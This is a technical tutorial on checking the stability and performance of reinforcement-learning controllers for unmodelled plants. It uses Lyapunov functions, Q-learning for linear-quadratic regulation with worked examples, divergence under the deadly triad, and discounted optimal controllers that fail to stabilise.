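# Verifying the stability and performance of controllers learned by reinforcement learning without a plant model

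## What would a guarantee about a controller for an unmodelled plant say?

Reinforcement learning is a family of methods by which a computer program learns to make decisions through trial and error. The program acts, receives a numerical score for the result, and adjusts its behaviour to score better. When its decisions drive a motor or a heater, the learned program is a controller. Engineers' proofs that conventional controllers work usually start from equations of motion for the thing controlled. Reinforcement learning can do without those equations, but Kushwaha and Biron (2025) point out in *A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions* that the basic method does not guarantee a stable result.

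A standard teaching example is a cart on a short track with a pole hinged to its top. The pole falls over unless the cart keeps moving underneath it. Engineers call the physical system under control the plant, which here is the cart, pole and track together. The plant's state consists of four numbers: the position and velocity of the cart, and the angle and angular velocity of the pole. The action is the horizontal force that a motor applies to the cart, updated many times a second. The controller, also called the policy, is the rule that turns the measured state into an action. The plant and controller form a closed loop because the state determines the force and the force changes the state.

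Vernade, Eberhard and colleagues (2026), in *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Control*, write the plant in the notation of control engineers as

$$s_{t+1} = f(s_t, a_t) + \eta_t,$$

where $s_t$ is the state at step $t$, $a_t$ the action, $f$ the map that carries one state to the next, and $\eta_t$ a disturbance such as a gust of air. Reinforcement learners more often write a probability distribution for the next state, $s_{t+1} \sim p(\cdot \mid s_t, a_t)$. Leaving disturbances aside, an equilibrium of the closed loop under a policy $\pi$ is a state $s^*$ that reproduces itself: $f(s^*, \pi(s^*)) = s^*$. The pole standing upright over a motionless cart in the middle of the track is one, provided that the policy applies no force there. The pole hanging straight down can be another, so an equilibrium is no achievement in itself.

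### Three meanings of "unmodelled"

A plant is unmodelled when neither the learner nor whoever checks the controller has access to its equations of motion. Three different situations fit this definition.

In the most limited case, the only information available is a record of states, actions and next states, perhaps with permission to collect more on the machine. *Off Policy Lyapunov Stability in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a learner in this position, which does not know the transition probabilities or the reward function and receives only the reward and the new state after each action. Collecting more data takes time on real hardware, and a failed trial may break something.

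Often, though, there is a simulator. The running example of Vernade and colleagues is the Half-Cheetah, a running robot that exists only in the physics program MuJoCo. The program contains equations, but the usual learning algorithms treat it as part of the outside world and only query it. A tester can restart it from any state, a million times if necessary, without damaging anything. Proving properties algebraically is harder, because code that computes collisions and ground contact seldom reduces to a formula that proof software accepts. Test results also describe the simulator, and the real machine may behave differently.

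The remaining possibility is to fit a model afterwards, which engineers call system identification. They record data and choose equations that reproduce them. The classical proof methods then apply in full to the fitted equations, but what they prove about the machine depends on the size of the fitting error. Vernade and colleagues fitted linear equations to 200,000 steps of Half-Cheetah joint motion and built an adaptive controller around them. No linear model can reproduce the robot's contact with the ground, and the gap between model and robot grew so large that they had to reset the model to the measured state at every step. The controller worked well in simulation, but because of the resets it no longer had the theoretical guarantee that holds for linear plants.

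### Stability and its variants

The Russian mathematician Aleksandr Lyapunov published the basic notion of stability in 1892. An equilibrium is stable if, for any distance $\varepsilon$, there is a smaller distance $\delta$ such that every trajectory starting within $\delta$ of the equilibrium stays within $\varepsilon$ of it forever. For the cart and pole, if the tolerance is one degree, there is some nudge small enough that the pole never leans further than that. Asymptotic stability also requires that trajectories starting near enough to the equilibrium converge to it.

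Convergence alone would not do. Dahleh, Dahleh and Verghese, in *Lectures on Dynamic Systems and Control*, give a system in polar coordinates,

$$\dot r = r(1-r), \qquad \dot\theta = \sin^2(\theta/2),$$

in which every trajectory except the one that sits at the origin ends up at the point $r=1$, $\theta=0$. Yet that point is unstable. A state displaced to a slightly positive angle drifts away and travels round the whole circle before it comes back. The equivalent for the pole would be a controller that meets a light push from one side by letting the pole drop and swinging it up again through a full turn. It recovers every time, and it does not balance the pole.

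The region of attraction is the set of starting states from which the closed loop converges. Tedrake (2024), in *Underactuated Robotics*, illustrates it with the one-variable system $\dot x = -x + x^3$. Near zero the first term dominates and the state converges to zero. Beyond $\pm 1$ the cubic term dominates and the state diverges, so the region of attraction is the interval from $-1$ to $1$. Tedrake notes that most robots, too, are not stable from every state. A claim that a controller "is stable" is therefore of little use to an operator unless it specifies the region.

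Disturbances call for weaker guarantees. If Tedrake's system also receives an unknown constant push $\alpha$ of size less than $1/4$, its resting point moves to an unknown position, but one can still show that a state starting with $x^2 \le 2/3$ never leaves that interval. Boundedness near an equilibrium has a standard definition, which *Toward Reliable Designs of Data-Driven Reinforcement Learning Tracking Control for Euler-Lagrange Systems* (2021) uses for learned controllers. A system is uniformly ultimately bounded with bound $b$ if, for every starting distance $a$ from the equilibrium, there is a number of steps $N$ after which the state stays within $b$ of it. $N$ may depend on $a$ and $b$ but not on the start time. The usefulness of this guarantee depends on the size of $b$, since half a degree of wobble and forty degrees of wobble can both satisfy the definition.

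For a plant with random behaviour, a guarantee can promise mean-square stability. *Reinforcement Learning for Control with Probabilistic Stability Guarantee* (Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) defines this as the average squared distance from the equilibrium, $\mathbb{E}\|s_t\|^2$, tending to zero from every starting state within some positive distance of it. Squaring the distance gives heavy weight to rare, large excursions, which is useful. But if random disturbances never die down, they keep pushing the state away from the equilibrium, so mean-square stability is impossible and the strongest available guarantee is some form of boundedness.

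A controller can have all of these properties and still let the cart hit the end of its track on the way to the middle. Kushwaha and Biron treat safety as a separate requirement, under which trajectories from the permitted starting states must never enter a set of forbidden states.

### The Lyapunov conditions

Checking stability straight from the definition would mean following every trajectory for ever. Lyapunov's method avoids this by way of a function $L$ that gives each state a single number. In discrete time the conditions are

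$$L(s^*) = 0, \qquad L(s) > 0, \qquad L\big(f(s,\pi(s))\big) - L(s) < 0,$$

with the two inequalities holding at every state $s \neq s^*$ in some region around the equilibrium. In continuous time the rate of change of $L$ along the motion takes the place of the difference. If $L$ merely never increases, the equilibrium is stable; if it strictly decreases, the equilibrium is asymptotically stable.

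The reason is easier to see if we treat $L$ as height in a bowl with the equilibrium at the bottom. Its contours are closed curves, one inside another. A state inside a contour cannot leave it, because it would have to go uphill. For any tolerance $\varepsilon$, some contour fits within that distance of the equilibrium, and some smaller distance $\delta$ fits inside the contour. A state that starts within $\delta$ of the equilibrium therefore stays within $\varepsilon$ of it, which is stability. For convergence, Dahleh and colleagues argue by contradiction. The height keeps falling and cannot go below zero, so it must level off at some value $c$. If $c$ were positive, the state would stay forever in a ring that excludes the bottom of the bowl. On that ring the rate of descent never drops below some fixed positive amount, so the height would eventually fall below zero, which is impossible.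 Hence $c = 0$, and because only the equilibrium has height zero, the state converges to it.

The fixed minimum descent depends on the closed loop being continuous. A policy that jumps between a few fixed force values can make the loop discontinuous. The usual remedy is to require an explicit margin, such as a decrease of at least some multiple of $\|s\|^2$ at each step.

In Tedrake's one-variable example, the function $L = x^2/2$ changes at the rate $x(-x + x^3) = -x^2 + x^4$, which is negative for every nonzero $x$ between $-1$ and $1$. This calculation gives the whole region of attraction without solving the equation of motion. In general, if $L$ decreases throughout a bounded set of the form $L(s) \le \rho$, that set lies inside the region of attraction, but the region may extend well beyond it. Failing to find a Lyapunov function does not show that the loop is unstable.

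A certificate is a function whose checked properties prove a claim in this way. Certificates are attractive for learned controllers because they can be checked without trusting, or even knowing, how the policy or the function was obtained.

### Cost, return and performance

Stability leaves open how fast the pole comes upright and how much force the motor spends. To grade that, a designer picks a cost for each step, commonly a weighted sum of squared deviations from the target plus a charge for squared force. Reinforcement learners work with the reward $r$, which is the cost with its sign reversed. Adding up the rewards of a run gives the return, usually in discounted form:

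$$\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t r_t .$$

The discount factor $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, makes each later step count for less. Han and colleagues used $\gamma = 0.995$ in a simulated cart-and-pole experiment. The weight of a step then halves about every 138 steps, so a mishap 1,000 steps ahead counts for less than one per cent of a mishap now. The value function $V^\pi(s)$ is the expected return from state $s$ when policy $\pi$ chooses every action. Temporal-difference learning, the method behind many learned controllers, estimates such functions from measurements.

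In reinforcement learning, performance means return, and success tends to mean a high score on a shared benchmark. In the Half-Cheetah benchmark, for example, the robot must run as far as it can within a time limit, using any gait. According to Vernade and colleagues, control engineers often regard optimality as a luxury. They put stability, respect for constraints and tolerance of disturbances first, and they expect a formal certificate of these properties. They usually use "performance" to mean the shape of the response: the settling time, after which the state stays in a narrow band around the target, or the overshoot, which is how far the state first swings past the target. A return combines all of this into one number, so the settling time and overshoot can't be recovered from it.

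### What evidence can support

The strongest claim is that the closed loop converges from every starting state in a set $G$. Only a proof can support this claim, and a single counterexample refutes it. The claim is only as reliable as the equations or assumptions used in the proof.

A probabilistic claim is more modest. Suppose a tester draws 300 starting states at random, runs the controller from each, and the pole stays up every time. If the true failure rate were one per cent or more, 300 successes in a row would occur less than five per cent of the time. The tester can therefore say, with 95 per cent confidence, that fewer than one per cent of starting states fail. This claim involves two probabilities, the share of starting states that fail and the risk that the sample was unrepresentative. It holds only for starting states drawn in the same way and runs of the same length, since a pole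 that is upright at step 500 may be down at step 600. Han and colleagues also address long-run behaviour. Their theorem uses a finite number of finite trajectories to give a lower bound on the probability that the system is mean-square stable. That probability applies to the verdict on the whole system, not to a share of starting states. The theorem also relies on assumptions about the plant, including that the closed loop settles into a single long-run distribution of states.

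Other claims only report test results. *Control Synthesis with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) estimated the region of attraction of learned pole-balancing controllers by testing starting states. The first attempt used 5,000 states, which the paper calls too few for statistical significance over so large a region. Spread evenly over four state variables, 5,000 points amount to about eight values of each. The next attempt worked outwards from starting states that had already succeeded, and the paper treated the area near the equilibrium as stable because stable states surrounded it. The resulting estimates can't support a guarantee about untested states, but they are good enough to compare two controllers. The one trained on the more realistic laboratory model recovered from a visibly larger region than the one trained on a linear model.

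### Why the Lyapunov condition seems to need a model

The decrease condition compares $L$ at a state with $L$ at that state's successor, and it has to hold at each of the infinitely many states in the region. If the plant's equations are known, the successor is an expression in $s$, and algebra or a verifier (software that proves an inequality over a whole region or returns a counterexample) can check all the states together. Without equations, each measured transition can be used to check the condition at only one state. If the plant is random, a single transition is not enough even for that, because the condition then concerns the average over possible successors and one observation shows only one of them. Han and colleagues conclude that a direct check would have to try every possible pair of consecutive states, which is impractical.

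One compromise is to check a fine grid of states. Tedrake notes that this can work if one assumes smoothness, so that a large enough decrease at one point implies a decrease at its neighbours. But a limit on how sharply the successor state can change with the current state is itself partial knowledge of the plant. Grids also grow quickly with the number of variables. A hundred values for each of the cart and pole's four variables make a hundred million states.

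Han and colleagues replace the infinitely many inequalities with a single one, which requires $L$ to decrease on average over the states that the closed loop visits. Measured runs provide an estimate of this average change. But $L$ can rise at some of those states even when the average change is negative, so inferring stability from the single inequality depends on Han and colleagues' further assumptions about the plant.

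## How does temporal-difference learning find a controller without a model?

A measured transition consists of a state, an action, a cost and the next state. Temporal-difference learning builds a controller from many such transitions by comparing predictions of future cost made one step apart. The calculation does not need the equations of motion because it uses the measured next state instead.

Written with costs instead of rewards, the value function of a policy $\pi$ is

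$$V^\pi(s_t) = \mathbb{E}\big[c_t + \gamma c_{t+1} + \gamma^2 c_{t+2} + \dots\big].$$

Everything after the first term is $\gamma$ times the same kind of sum, started one step later. Hence

$$V^\pi(s_t) = \mathbb{E}\big[c_t + \gamma V^\pi(s_{t+1})\big],$$

which is the Bellman equation. A learner that has only an estimate $V$ can check it against each transition. The mismatch is the temporal-difference error,

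$$\delta_t = c_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t).$$

A positive error means that the step led to a higher cost than $V$ predicted. The learner then raises its estimate by a fraction $\alpha$ of the error: $V(s_t) \leftarrow V(s_t) + \alpha\,\delta_t$. This correction relies on another estimate, $V(s_{t+1})$, a practice called bootstrapping. It lets the learner update after every step without waiting to see the whole future.

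A plant with one state variable is small enough to follow by hand. Let the next state be

$$x' = 2x + u,$$

where $x$ is the state and $u$ the action, in control engineers' notation. Left alone, the state doubles at every step. The cost of a step is $x^2 + u^2$, there is no discount ($\gamma = 1$), and the controller is $u = -Kx$ with a fixed number $K$, the gain. The closed loop is then $x' = (2-K)x$. It converges to zero exactly when the multiplier $2-K$ lies between $-1$ and $1$, which means a gain between 1 and 3. The learner knows none of this and sees only the measurements.

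With $K = 1.5$, the state halves at each step, and a step from $x$ costs $3.25x^2$. Suppose the learner fits a value function $V(x) = px^2$, starting from $p = 0$. From $x = 1$ it observes a cost of 3.25 and a next state of 0.5, so the corrected estimate is $3.25 + 0.25p$. Repeating the full correction gives 3.25, 4.063, 4.266 and so on, approaching 4.333. *Data-Driven LQR using Reinforcement Learning and Quadratic Neural Networks* (Asri and Rodrigues, 2023) proves that this repetition converges from any first guess if the policy stabilises a linear plant. After $i$ rounds, the estimate is the sum of $i$ real costs and the first guess applied to the state $i$ steps later. As that state goes to zero, the influence of the guess disappears.

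### From predicting costs to choosing actions

Knowing $V^\pi$ isn't enough to improve the controller. To compare two actions, the learner would have to know which state each leads to, and that requires the plant's equations. The Q-function avoids the difficulty by including the action among its arguments. $Q^\pi(s,a)$ is the expected cost of taking action $a$ in state $s$ and following $\pi$ from then on. It has its own Bellman equation, which leads to the update

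$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\big[c + \gamma Q(s', \pi(s')) - Q(s,a)\big].$$

The state $s$, action $a$, cost $c$ and next state $s'$ are measured, and the learner can compute the remaining terms from its own estimate and policy. The action $a$ need not be the one $\pi$ would have chosen, so the learner can evaluate $\pi$ using data collected under a different controller, called off-policy data.

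Policy iteration alternates two operations. Evaluation estimates $Q^\pi$ for the current policy. Improvement then replaces the policy with $\pi'(s) = \arg\min_a Q^\pi(s,a)$, the action with the lowest predicted cost in each state. Chris Watkins's original Q-learning, from his doctoral thesis of 1989, merges the two by putting the minimum inside the update:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\big[c + \gamma \min_b Q(s', b) - Q(s,a)\big].$$

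In *Reinforcement Learning Applied to Linear Quadratic Regulation*, Bradtke calls this the optimizing rule and the earlier update the policy-based rule. Watkins and Peter Dayan proved in 1992 that the optimizing rule converges when the learner keeps a table with a separate number for each pair of state and action. A cart's position and a motor's force vary continuously, so a table can't have an entry for every pair.

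### The linear-quadratic case

The Q-function has a known shape for the continuous plants in linear quadratic regulation. The plant is $x' = Ax + Bu$, with matrices $A$ and $B$, and the cost is $x^\top S x + u^\top R u$, with positive definite weights $S$ and $R$. A cart and pole roughly fits this description when the pole is close to upright. Bradtke, Ydstie and Barto (1994), in *Adaptive linear quadratic control using policy iteration*, proved that a form of Q-learning converges to the optimal controller for linear quadratic regulation, which they describe as the first such result for a continuous problem.

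If a linear policy $u = -Kx$ stabilises the plant, its future cost is a quadratic function $x^\top P x$. Substituting this into the definition of the Q-function gives

$$Q(x,u) = \begin{bmatrix} x \\ u \end{bmatrix}^{\!\top} \! H \begin{bmatrix} x \\ u \end{bmatrix}, \qquad
H = \begin{bmatrix} S + \gamma A^\top P A & \gamma A^\top P B \\ \gamma B^\top P A & R + \gamma B^\top P B \end{bmatrix}.$$

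The formula for $H$ contains $A$ and $B$, but the learner doesn't use the formula. It treats the entries of $H$ as unknowns and fits them to the Bellman equation,

$$Q(x,u) - \gamma\, Q(x', -Kx') = x^\top S x + u^\top R u .$$

$Q$ is quadratic in the state and action but linear in the entries of $H$, so each transition gives one linear equation in those entries, and least squares solves the equations together. With $n$ state variables and $m$ inputs, the symmetric matrix $H$ has $(n+m)(n+m+1)/2$ distinct entries. The cart and pole has 15, so it needs at least 15 transitions. The actions must also vary independently of the state, usually through added noise, or the equations will be redundant.

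Once $H$ is known, improvement takes one line. Setting the derivative of $Q$ with respect to $u$ to zero gives

$$u = -H_{uu}^{-1} H_{ux}\, x,$$

so the new gain is $H_{uu}^{-1}H_{ux}$, built from two blocks of the fitted matrix.

The plant $x' = 2x + u$ has three unknowns, $h_{xx}$, $h_{xu}$ and $h_{uu}$. Three transitions are enough to find them. Here are the equations that they supply for the policy $K = 1.5$:

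| State | Action | Cost | Next state | Resulting equation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | $-3h_{xx} + 12h_{xu} - 9h_{uu} = 1$ |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | $-h_{xx} + 3h_{xu} - 1.25h_{uu} = 1$ |
| 1 | −1 | 2 | 1 | $h_{xu} - 1.25h_{uu} = 2$ |

In the first row, for example, the predicted cost of the pair $(1, 0)$ is $h_{xx}$. The next state is 2, where the policy would apply $-3$, and the predicted cost of the pair $(2,-3)$ is $4h_{xx} - 12h_{xu} + 9h_{uu}$. The first prediction minus the second must equal the observed cost of 1.

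The solution is $h_{xx} = 18.333$, $h_{xu} = 8.667$ and $h_{uu} = 5.333$. The cost of following the policy from $x = 1$ is $Q(1, -1.5) = 4.333$, which matches the step-by-step calculation. The new gain is $8.667/5.333 = 1.625$. Reusing the same three transitions with $-1.625x'$ as the next action gives a gain of 1.61806. The optimal gain is $(1+\sqrt5)/2 \approx 1.61803$, with a cost coefficient of 4.236. After two rounds, the gain is within 0.0001 of the optimum, and neither round used the plant's coefficients.

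Bradtke tested the algorithm on a simulated flexible beam supported at both ends. The system had 20 state variables, and the controller could apply an acceleration at one point. $H$ had 231 unknown entries, and each round of policy iteration used 500 time steps. After eight rounds, the controller was so close to the optimum that rounding errors limited further progress. The added noise did not formally satisfy the excitation condition of the convergence theorem, but it worked very well in the experiment.

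### Why each new gain stabilises the plant

The learner will want to run the improved controller on the plant, so each new gain must keep the loop stable. With no discount, the reason that it does comes straight from the Lyapunov conditions. Let $V$ be the true cost function of the old policy. The new action minimises the cost of one step plus $V$ at the next state. It therefore cannot do worse by that measure than the old action, whose total is $V(x)$:

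$$c(x,\pi'(x)) + V(x') \le V(x), \qquad\text{so}\qquad V(x') - V(x) \le -c(x,\pi'(x)) < 0$$

for every $x$ other than zero. The old policy's cost function is thus a Lyapunov function for the new policy. In the example, $V = 4.333x^2$ and the gain 1.625 carries $x$ to $0.375x$, where $V$ is $0.609x^2$. The drop of $3.724x^2$ exceeds the cost of the step, $3.641x^2$. With a discount the same reasoning shows only that $\gamma V(x')$ is smaller than $V(x)$, which allows $V$ itself to rise.

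Gary Hewer proved the full result in 1971 for linear plants with known matrices. Policy iteration that starts from a stabilising gain produces only stabilising gains, and the cost matrices never increase. The gains and cost matrices both converge to the optimum (restated in Pang and Jiang, 2021, *Robust Reinforcement Learning*). Close to the optimum, the error after each round is at most a constant times the square of the previous error. Least squares on noise-free data reproduces Hewer's iteration exactly, so the guarantee also applies to the learner.

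Noise in real data makes the fitted $H$ slightly wrong. Pang and Jiang show that policy iteration tolerates small enough errors. For every stabilising first gain, there is some error size below which all later gains still stabilise the plant and the cost ends up near the optimum. The permitted error depends on the first gain and on the plant, so it is hard to tell without a model whether a particular data set meets the requirement.

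### A start that does not stabilise

The 1994 abstract lists two conditions for convergence: the inputs can steer the plant's whole state, and the data are persistently exciting. Bradtke's statement of the theorem adds a third, that the first policy is stabilising. The small plant shows what happens when the first policy is not stabilising.

Take $K = 0.6$. The closed loop is $x' = 1.4x$, the state grows without limit, and the true cost from any nonzero state is infinite. Yet the Bellman equation for $V = px^2$ reads

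$$p = 1.36 + 1.96\,p,$$

and it has the solution $p = -1.42$. This says that a sum of squares is negative. The algebra has applied the formula for a geometric series, $1.36/(1 - 1.96)$, to a series that diverges.

Least squares returns this solution without a warning. From the same three transitions it finds $h_{xu} = -2.833$ and $h_{uu} = -0.417$. Because $h_{uu}$ is negative, the fitted $Q$ curves downwards in $u$. The improvement formula selects the action where the derivative of $Q$ is zero, which is now the action with the highest fitted cost. The new gain is 6.8 and the loop multiplier is $-4.8$, much worse than the previous 1.4. If the plant stayed linear, a deviation of one millimetre would grow to more than six kilometres in ten steps.

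Repeated temporal-difference updates would have exposed the problem. Starting from $p = 0$, they give 1.36, 4.03, 9.25 and so on, growing without bound because the true cost is infinite. Solving the equation directly is faster but doesn't show this growth, though checking the sign of the solution can still reveal the problem. For a linear plant with exact data, no discount and a positive definite $S$, the fitted cost matrix $P$ is positive definite if and only if the gain stabilises the plant.

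If the iteration is continued on paper, it happens to recover. The gain falls from 6.8 to 3.749 and then to 2.317, which is inside the stabilising range, and later gains approach 1.618. No theorem guarantees this recovery, and an operator who applied each gain to the machine in turn would have run three diverging controllers before reaching a stabilising one. Policy iteration is therefore guaranteed to improve only a controller that already stabilises the system. Doing nothing is a stabilising start for a heater that cools by itself, but a pole that falls over by itself needs a stabilising controller from another source.

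### Weakening the requirement

Value iteration doesn't need a stabilising policy, because it never solves for the infinite-horizon cost of a fixed one. It starts from any nonnegative quadratic guess $V_0$ and repeatedly extends the horizon by one step:

$$V_{j+1}(x) = \min_u \big[c(x,u) + V_j(x')\big].$$

The data-based version fits a quadratic $Q$ to the observed values of $c + V_j(x')$ in each round, then minimises it over $u$. For $x' = 2x + u$ and $V_0 = 0$, the cost coefficients are 1, 3, 4, 4.2, 4.231 and so on, and the corresponding gains are 0, 1, 1.5, 1.6 and 1.615. The estimates cannot become negative, so the iteration cannot converge to a false solution like $-1.42$.

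In exchange for this safety, value iteration converges more slowly. Near the optimum, each round of value iteration on this plant cuts the error by a factor of about seven, while each round of policy iteration roughly squares it. The early gains also fail to stabilise the plant. The state doubles at each step with a gain of 0 and stays constant with a gain of 1. These gains do no harm if the learner works from recorded transitions and does not apply the gains to the machine. Recording transitions from an unstable plant is also difficult in practice, and is usually done in short runs.

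*Optimal Output Feedback Learning Control for Discrete-Time Linear Quadratic Regulation* (Xie, Guay and colleagues, 2025) combines value iteration and policy iteration. It presents a stability test that uses only data, and a scheme based on that test that switches between the two methods. The scheme relaxes the requirement to start from a stabilising controller and converges faster than value iteration alone.

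Xie and colleagues also drop the assumption that sensors measure the full state. A cart-and-pole rig, for example, may measure a position and an angle but neither velocity. They pass the recorded inputs and outputs through filters of their own design and collect the filter states in a longer vector $\eta$. They prove that the true state equals $M\eta$ for some fixed matrix $M$, so the least-squares method can use $\eta$ in place of $x$ without knowledge of $M$. Earlier schemes of this kind were exact only after an internal estimate of the state had converged. Xie and colleagues add components to $\eta$ that account for the initial estimation error, so the equality holds from the first step. The vector has $n(m+p+1)$ entries, where $p$ here is the number of measured outputs. For a cart and pole with two sensors, $\eta$ has 16 entries, and the number of unknowns in the Q-function rises from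 15 to 153.

A plant may also change its behaviour abruptly, as a power network does when a line fails. *Model-Free Q-Learning for Infinite-Horizon Stochastic Linear Quadratic Problems with Regime Switching* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) treats plants that jump at random among several linear modes, with noise whose size depends on the state and the action. The controller has one gain for each mode, so the active mode must be known. Because the plant may jump, the cost of being in one mode depends on the costs of the others, which complicates the usual equations. Zhang and colleagues avoid this complication by measuring the cost of whole trajectories, jumps included. Their algorithms need none of the plant's matrices, whereas the earlier method in *Data-driven policy iteration algorithm for continuous-time stochastic linear-quadratic optimal control problems* (Zhang and Li, 2022) needed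 one of them for the single-mode problem.

Zhang and colleagues prove that every set of gains their algorithms produce is stabilising in the mean-square sense and that the gains converge to the optimum. But the proof again begins with a known stabilising set, one gain per mode. It also uses exact expected costs, which the implementation estimates by averaging over a finite number of sample runs. Zhang and colleagues cite a Q-learning method by Corrado Possieri and Mario Sassano that needs no known stabilising policy for deterministic linear plants in continuous time.

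### Neural networks as actor and critic

The Q-function of a nonlinear plant is generally not quadratic, and its shape is unknown, so researchers usually represent it with a neural network, a flexible function with thousands or millions of adjustable weights. Asri and Rodrigues point out that training may stop at weights that are only locally best, that choosing the network's structure takes trial and error, and that a convergence proof is difficult or unattainable. There is also no formula for the action that minimises the network's output. Their own method uses a network whose output is exactly quadratic, so the gain formula still applies, but this restricts the method to linear plants.

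For general plants, a second network replaces the gain formula. The critic $Q_w(s,a)$, with weights $w$, predicts the cost. The actor $\pi_\theta(s)$, with weights $\theta$, is the controller. Training adjusts $w$ to reduce the squared temporal-difference error over recorded transitions, and adjusts $\theta$ in small steps to lower $Q_w(s, \pi_\theta(s))$. These updates correspond to evaluation and improvement in policy iteration, except that they run concurrently, without either one finishing first.

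Deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG) is the basic algorithm of this type for continuous actions. It stores transitions in a replay buffer and trains on random samples from it. Consecutive measurements resemble one another, and random sampling breaks up the repetition. Replay also gets more use out of each transition, which matters when plant time is expensive. DDPG keeps slowly changing copies of both networks, called target networks, and computes the critic's target from them:

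$$y = c + \gamma\, Q_{w^-}\big(s', \pi_{\theta^-}(s')\big).$$

Here $w^-$ and $\theta^-$ are the weights of the copies. After each update, they move a small fraction of the way, often 0.5%, towards the current weights. Without the copies, every change to the critic would immediately shift the target it is trained to match.

Twin delayed DDPG (TD3) reduces a bias towards underestimating cost. This bias arises because the actor is trained to choose actions with a low predicted cost, and some of those predictions are low only because the critic is wrong. TD3 trains two critics and uses the higher of their predicted costs in the target. It also updates the actor less often than the critics and adds a little noise to the action used in the target, so that a narrow dip in the predicted cost has less effect.

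Soft actor-critic (SAC) also has paired critics, but its policy is random. The actor outputs a probability distribution, and the algorithm draws the action from it. The training objective rewards randomness as well as low cost, which keeps the policy exploring. Engineers often deploy only the average action, so the deployed controller differs slightly from the policy whose cost the critics learned to predict.

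### How the critic can diverge

All three algorithms combine function approximation, bootstrapping and off-policy data. The lecture slides *Off-policy methods with approximation* call this combination the "deadly triad" because any two are safe together, but all three can make the weights diverge to infinity. This can happen even with linear approximation and a fixed policy.

John Tsitsiklis and Benjamin Van Roy devised a very small example in 1997, which Whiteson (2020), in *Intro to Reinforcement Learning*, summarises. State 1 leads to state 2, and suppose that state 2 leads back to itself. Every cost is zero, so the true value of both states is zero. The approximation has a single weight, with $V(1) = w$ and $V(2) = 2w$. If the learner updates only on transitions out of state 1, the temporal-difference error is

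$$\delta = 0 + \gamma \cdot 2w - w = (2\gamma - 1)\,w.$$

When $\gamma$ is above one half, the error has the same sign as $w$, so each update pushes $w$ further from zero. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and a step size of 0.1, $w$ grows by 9.8 per cent per update, which multiplies it by more than 10,000 over 100 updates.

Because $V(1)$ and $V(2)$ share a weight, raising $V(1)$ also raises $V(2)$. Bootstrapping then feeds the higher $V(2)$ back into the target for $V(1)$. The data leave out state 2, where the plant would spend its time, so no update from that state brings $V(2)$ back down.

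Hanna, in lectures at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, points out that practitioners can weaken each ingredient by degrees. They can reduce bootstrapping by using target networks or by using several measured costs before the first estimate. Larger networks tie the values of different states together less tightly, and controlling how data are sampled from the replay buffer limits how far they depart from the current policy. In the two-state example, a target network slows the growth, but if the weight settles fully between copies, each copy is still 1.98 times the last. Using measured costs for 69 steps before using an estimate would stop the divergence, since $2 \times 0.99^{69}$ is just below 1.

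Such algorithms often work in practice. Van Hasselt, Doron and Strub (2018) note in *Deep Reinforcement Learning And The Deadly Triad* that several successful algorithms contain all three ingredients, and conclude that the theory is at least partly incomplete. This success is reassuring for someone who wants a controller, but it can't be used to verify a particular one.

The linear-quadratic method also has all three ingredients, but it avoids this kind of divergence by solving the Bellman equation directly. In the two-state example, solving $(2\gamma - 1)w = 0$ gives the correct answer, $w = 0$. Bradtke stresses that the method's convergence proof also requires the approximator to have exactly the same form as the true Q-function. A neural critic of an unmodelled nonlinear plant is not guaranteed to meet this requirement.

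### Convergence of the learning and stability of the loop

Learning changes the weights or gains from round to round, while control changes the plant's state from step to step under a fixed controller. Either process can settle without the other. For example, the gain 1.5 stabilises $x' = 2x + u$ before any learning has taken place, and an actor may already balance the pole while the critic's weights are still drifting.

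The reverse case is more dangerous. For this plant, one round of policy iteration reduces to

$$K_{\text{new}} = \frac{K^2 + 1}{2K - 1},$$

which is Newton's method for the equation $K^2 - K - 1 = 0$. The equation has two roots, 1.618 and $-0.618$. A start above 0.5 leads to the first and a start below 0.5 to the second. From $K = 0.4$ the gains run $-5.8$, $-2.749$, $-1.317$, $-0.752$, $-0.625$ and on to $-0.618$. The learning has converged just as neatly as it did from 1.5, but the final controller multiplies the state by 2.618 at every step.

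Bradtke found the same problem in the optimizing rule. For the plant $x' = x + u$ with $\gamma = 0.9$, the equations for $H$ have two solutions. One gives the optimal controller, which multiplies the state by 0.41 per step, and the other gives a controller that multiplies it by 2.7. In Bradtke's experiments, the algorithm converged to whichever solution was closer to the initial estimate.

The temporal-difference error also does not show which of the two outcomes has occurred. At $K = -0.618$, the fitted value function satisfies the Bellman equation exactly, so the error is zero on every transition the plant could produce, even when the state is diverging.

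## Does a high return mean that the closed loop is stable?

A false solution of the Bellman equation can lead a learner to settle on a diverging controller, but so can the correct solution. When future rewards are discounted, the controller with the highest possible return may let the state grow, because the later steps, where the growth is penalized most, have little weight in the return.

### An optimal controller that diverges

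The plant $x' = 2x + u$ with cost $x^2 + u^2$ shows the effect once a discount factor enters. Long, Cortés and Atanasov (2025), in *Certifying Stability of Reinforcement Learning Policies using Generalized Lyapunov Functions*, take this example from Postoyan, Busoniu and colleagues (2017), in *Stability Analysis of Discrete-Time Infinite-Horizon Optimal Control with Discounted Cost*. The optimal cost still has the form $px^2$, and it satisfies

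$$p x^2 = \min_u \big[x^2 + u^2 + \gamma p\,(2x+u)^2\big].$$

Let $q = \gamma p$. Setting the derivative with respect to $u$ to zero gives

$$u = -\frac{2q}{1+q}\,x, \qquad\text{so}\qquad x' = \frac{2}{1+q}\,x .$$

The loop converges exactly when $q$ is greater than 1. Putting the optimal action back into the Bellman equation gives a quadratic equation for $q$:

$$q^2 + (1-5\gamma)\,q - \gamma = 0 .$$

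The left side is negative at $q = 0$ and equals $2 - 6\gamma$ at $q = 1$. Its positive root therefore lies above 1 only if $2 - 6\gamma < 0$, or $\gamma > 1/3$. For any smaller discount factor, the optimal controller does not stabilise the plant.

| Discount factor γ | Optimal gain | Loop multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.618 | 0.382 |
| 0.9 | 1.578 | 0.422 |
| 0.5 | 1.281 | 0.719 |
| 1/3 | 1 | 1 |
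| 0.3 | 0.920 | 1.080 |
| 0.1 | 0.266 | 1.734 |

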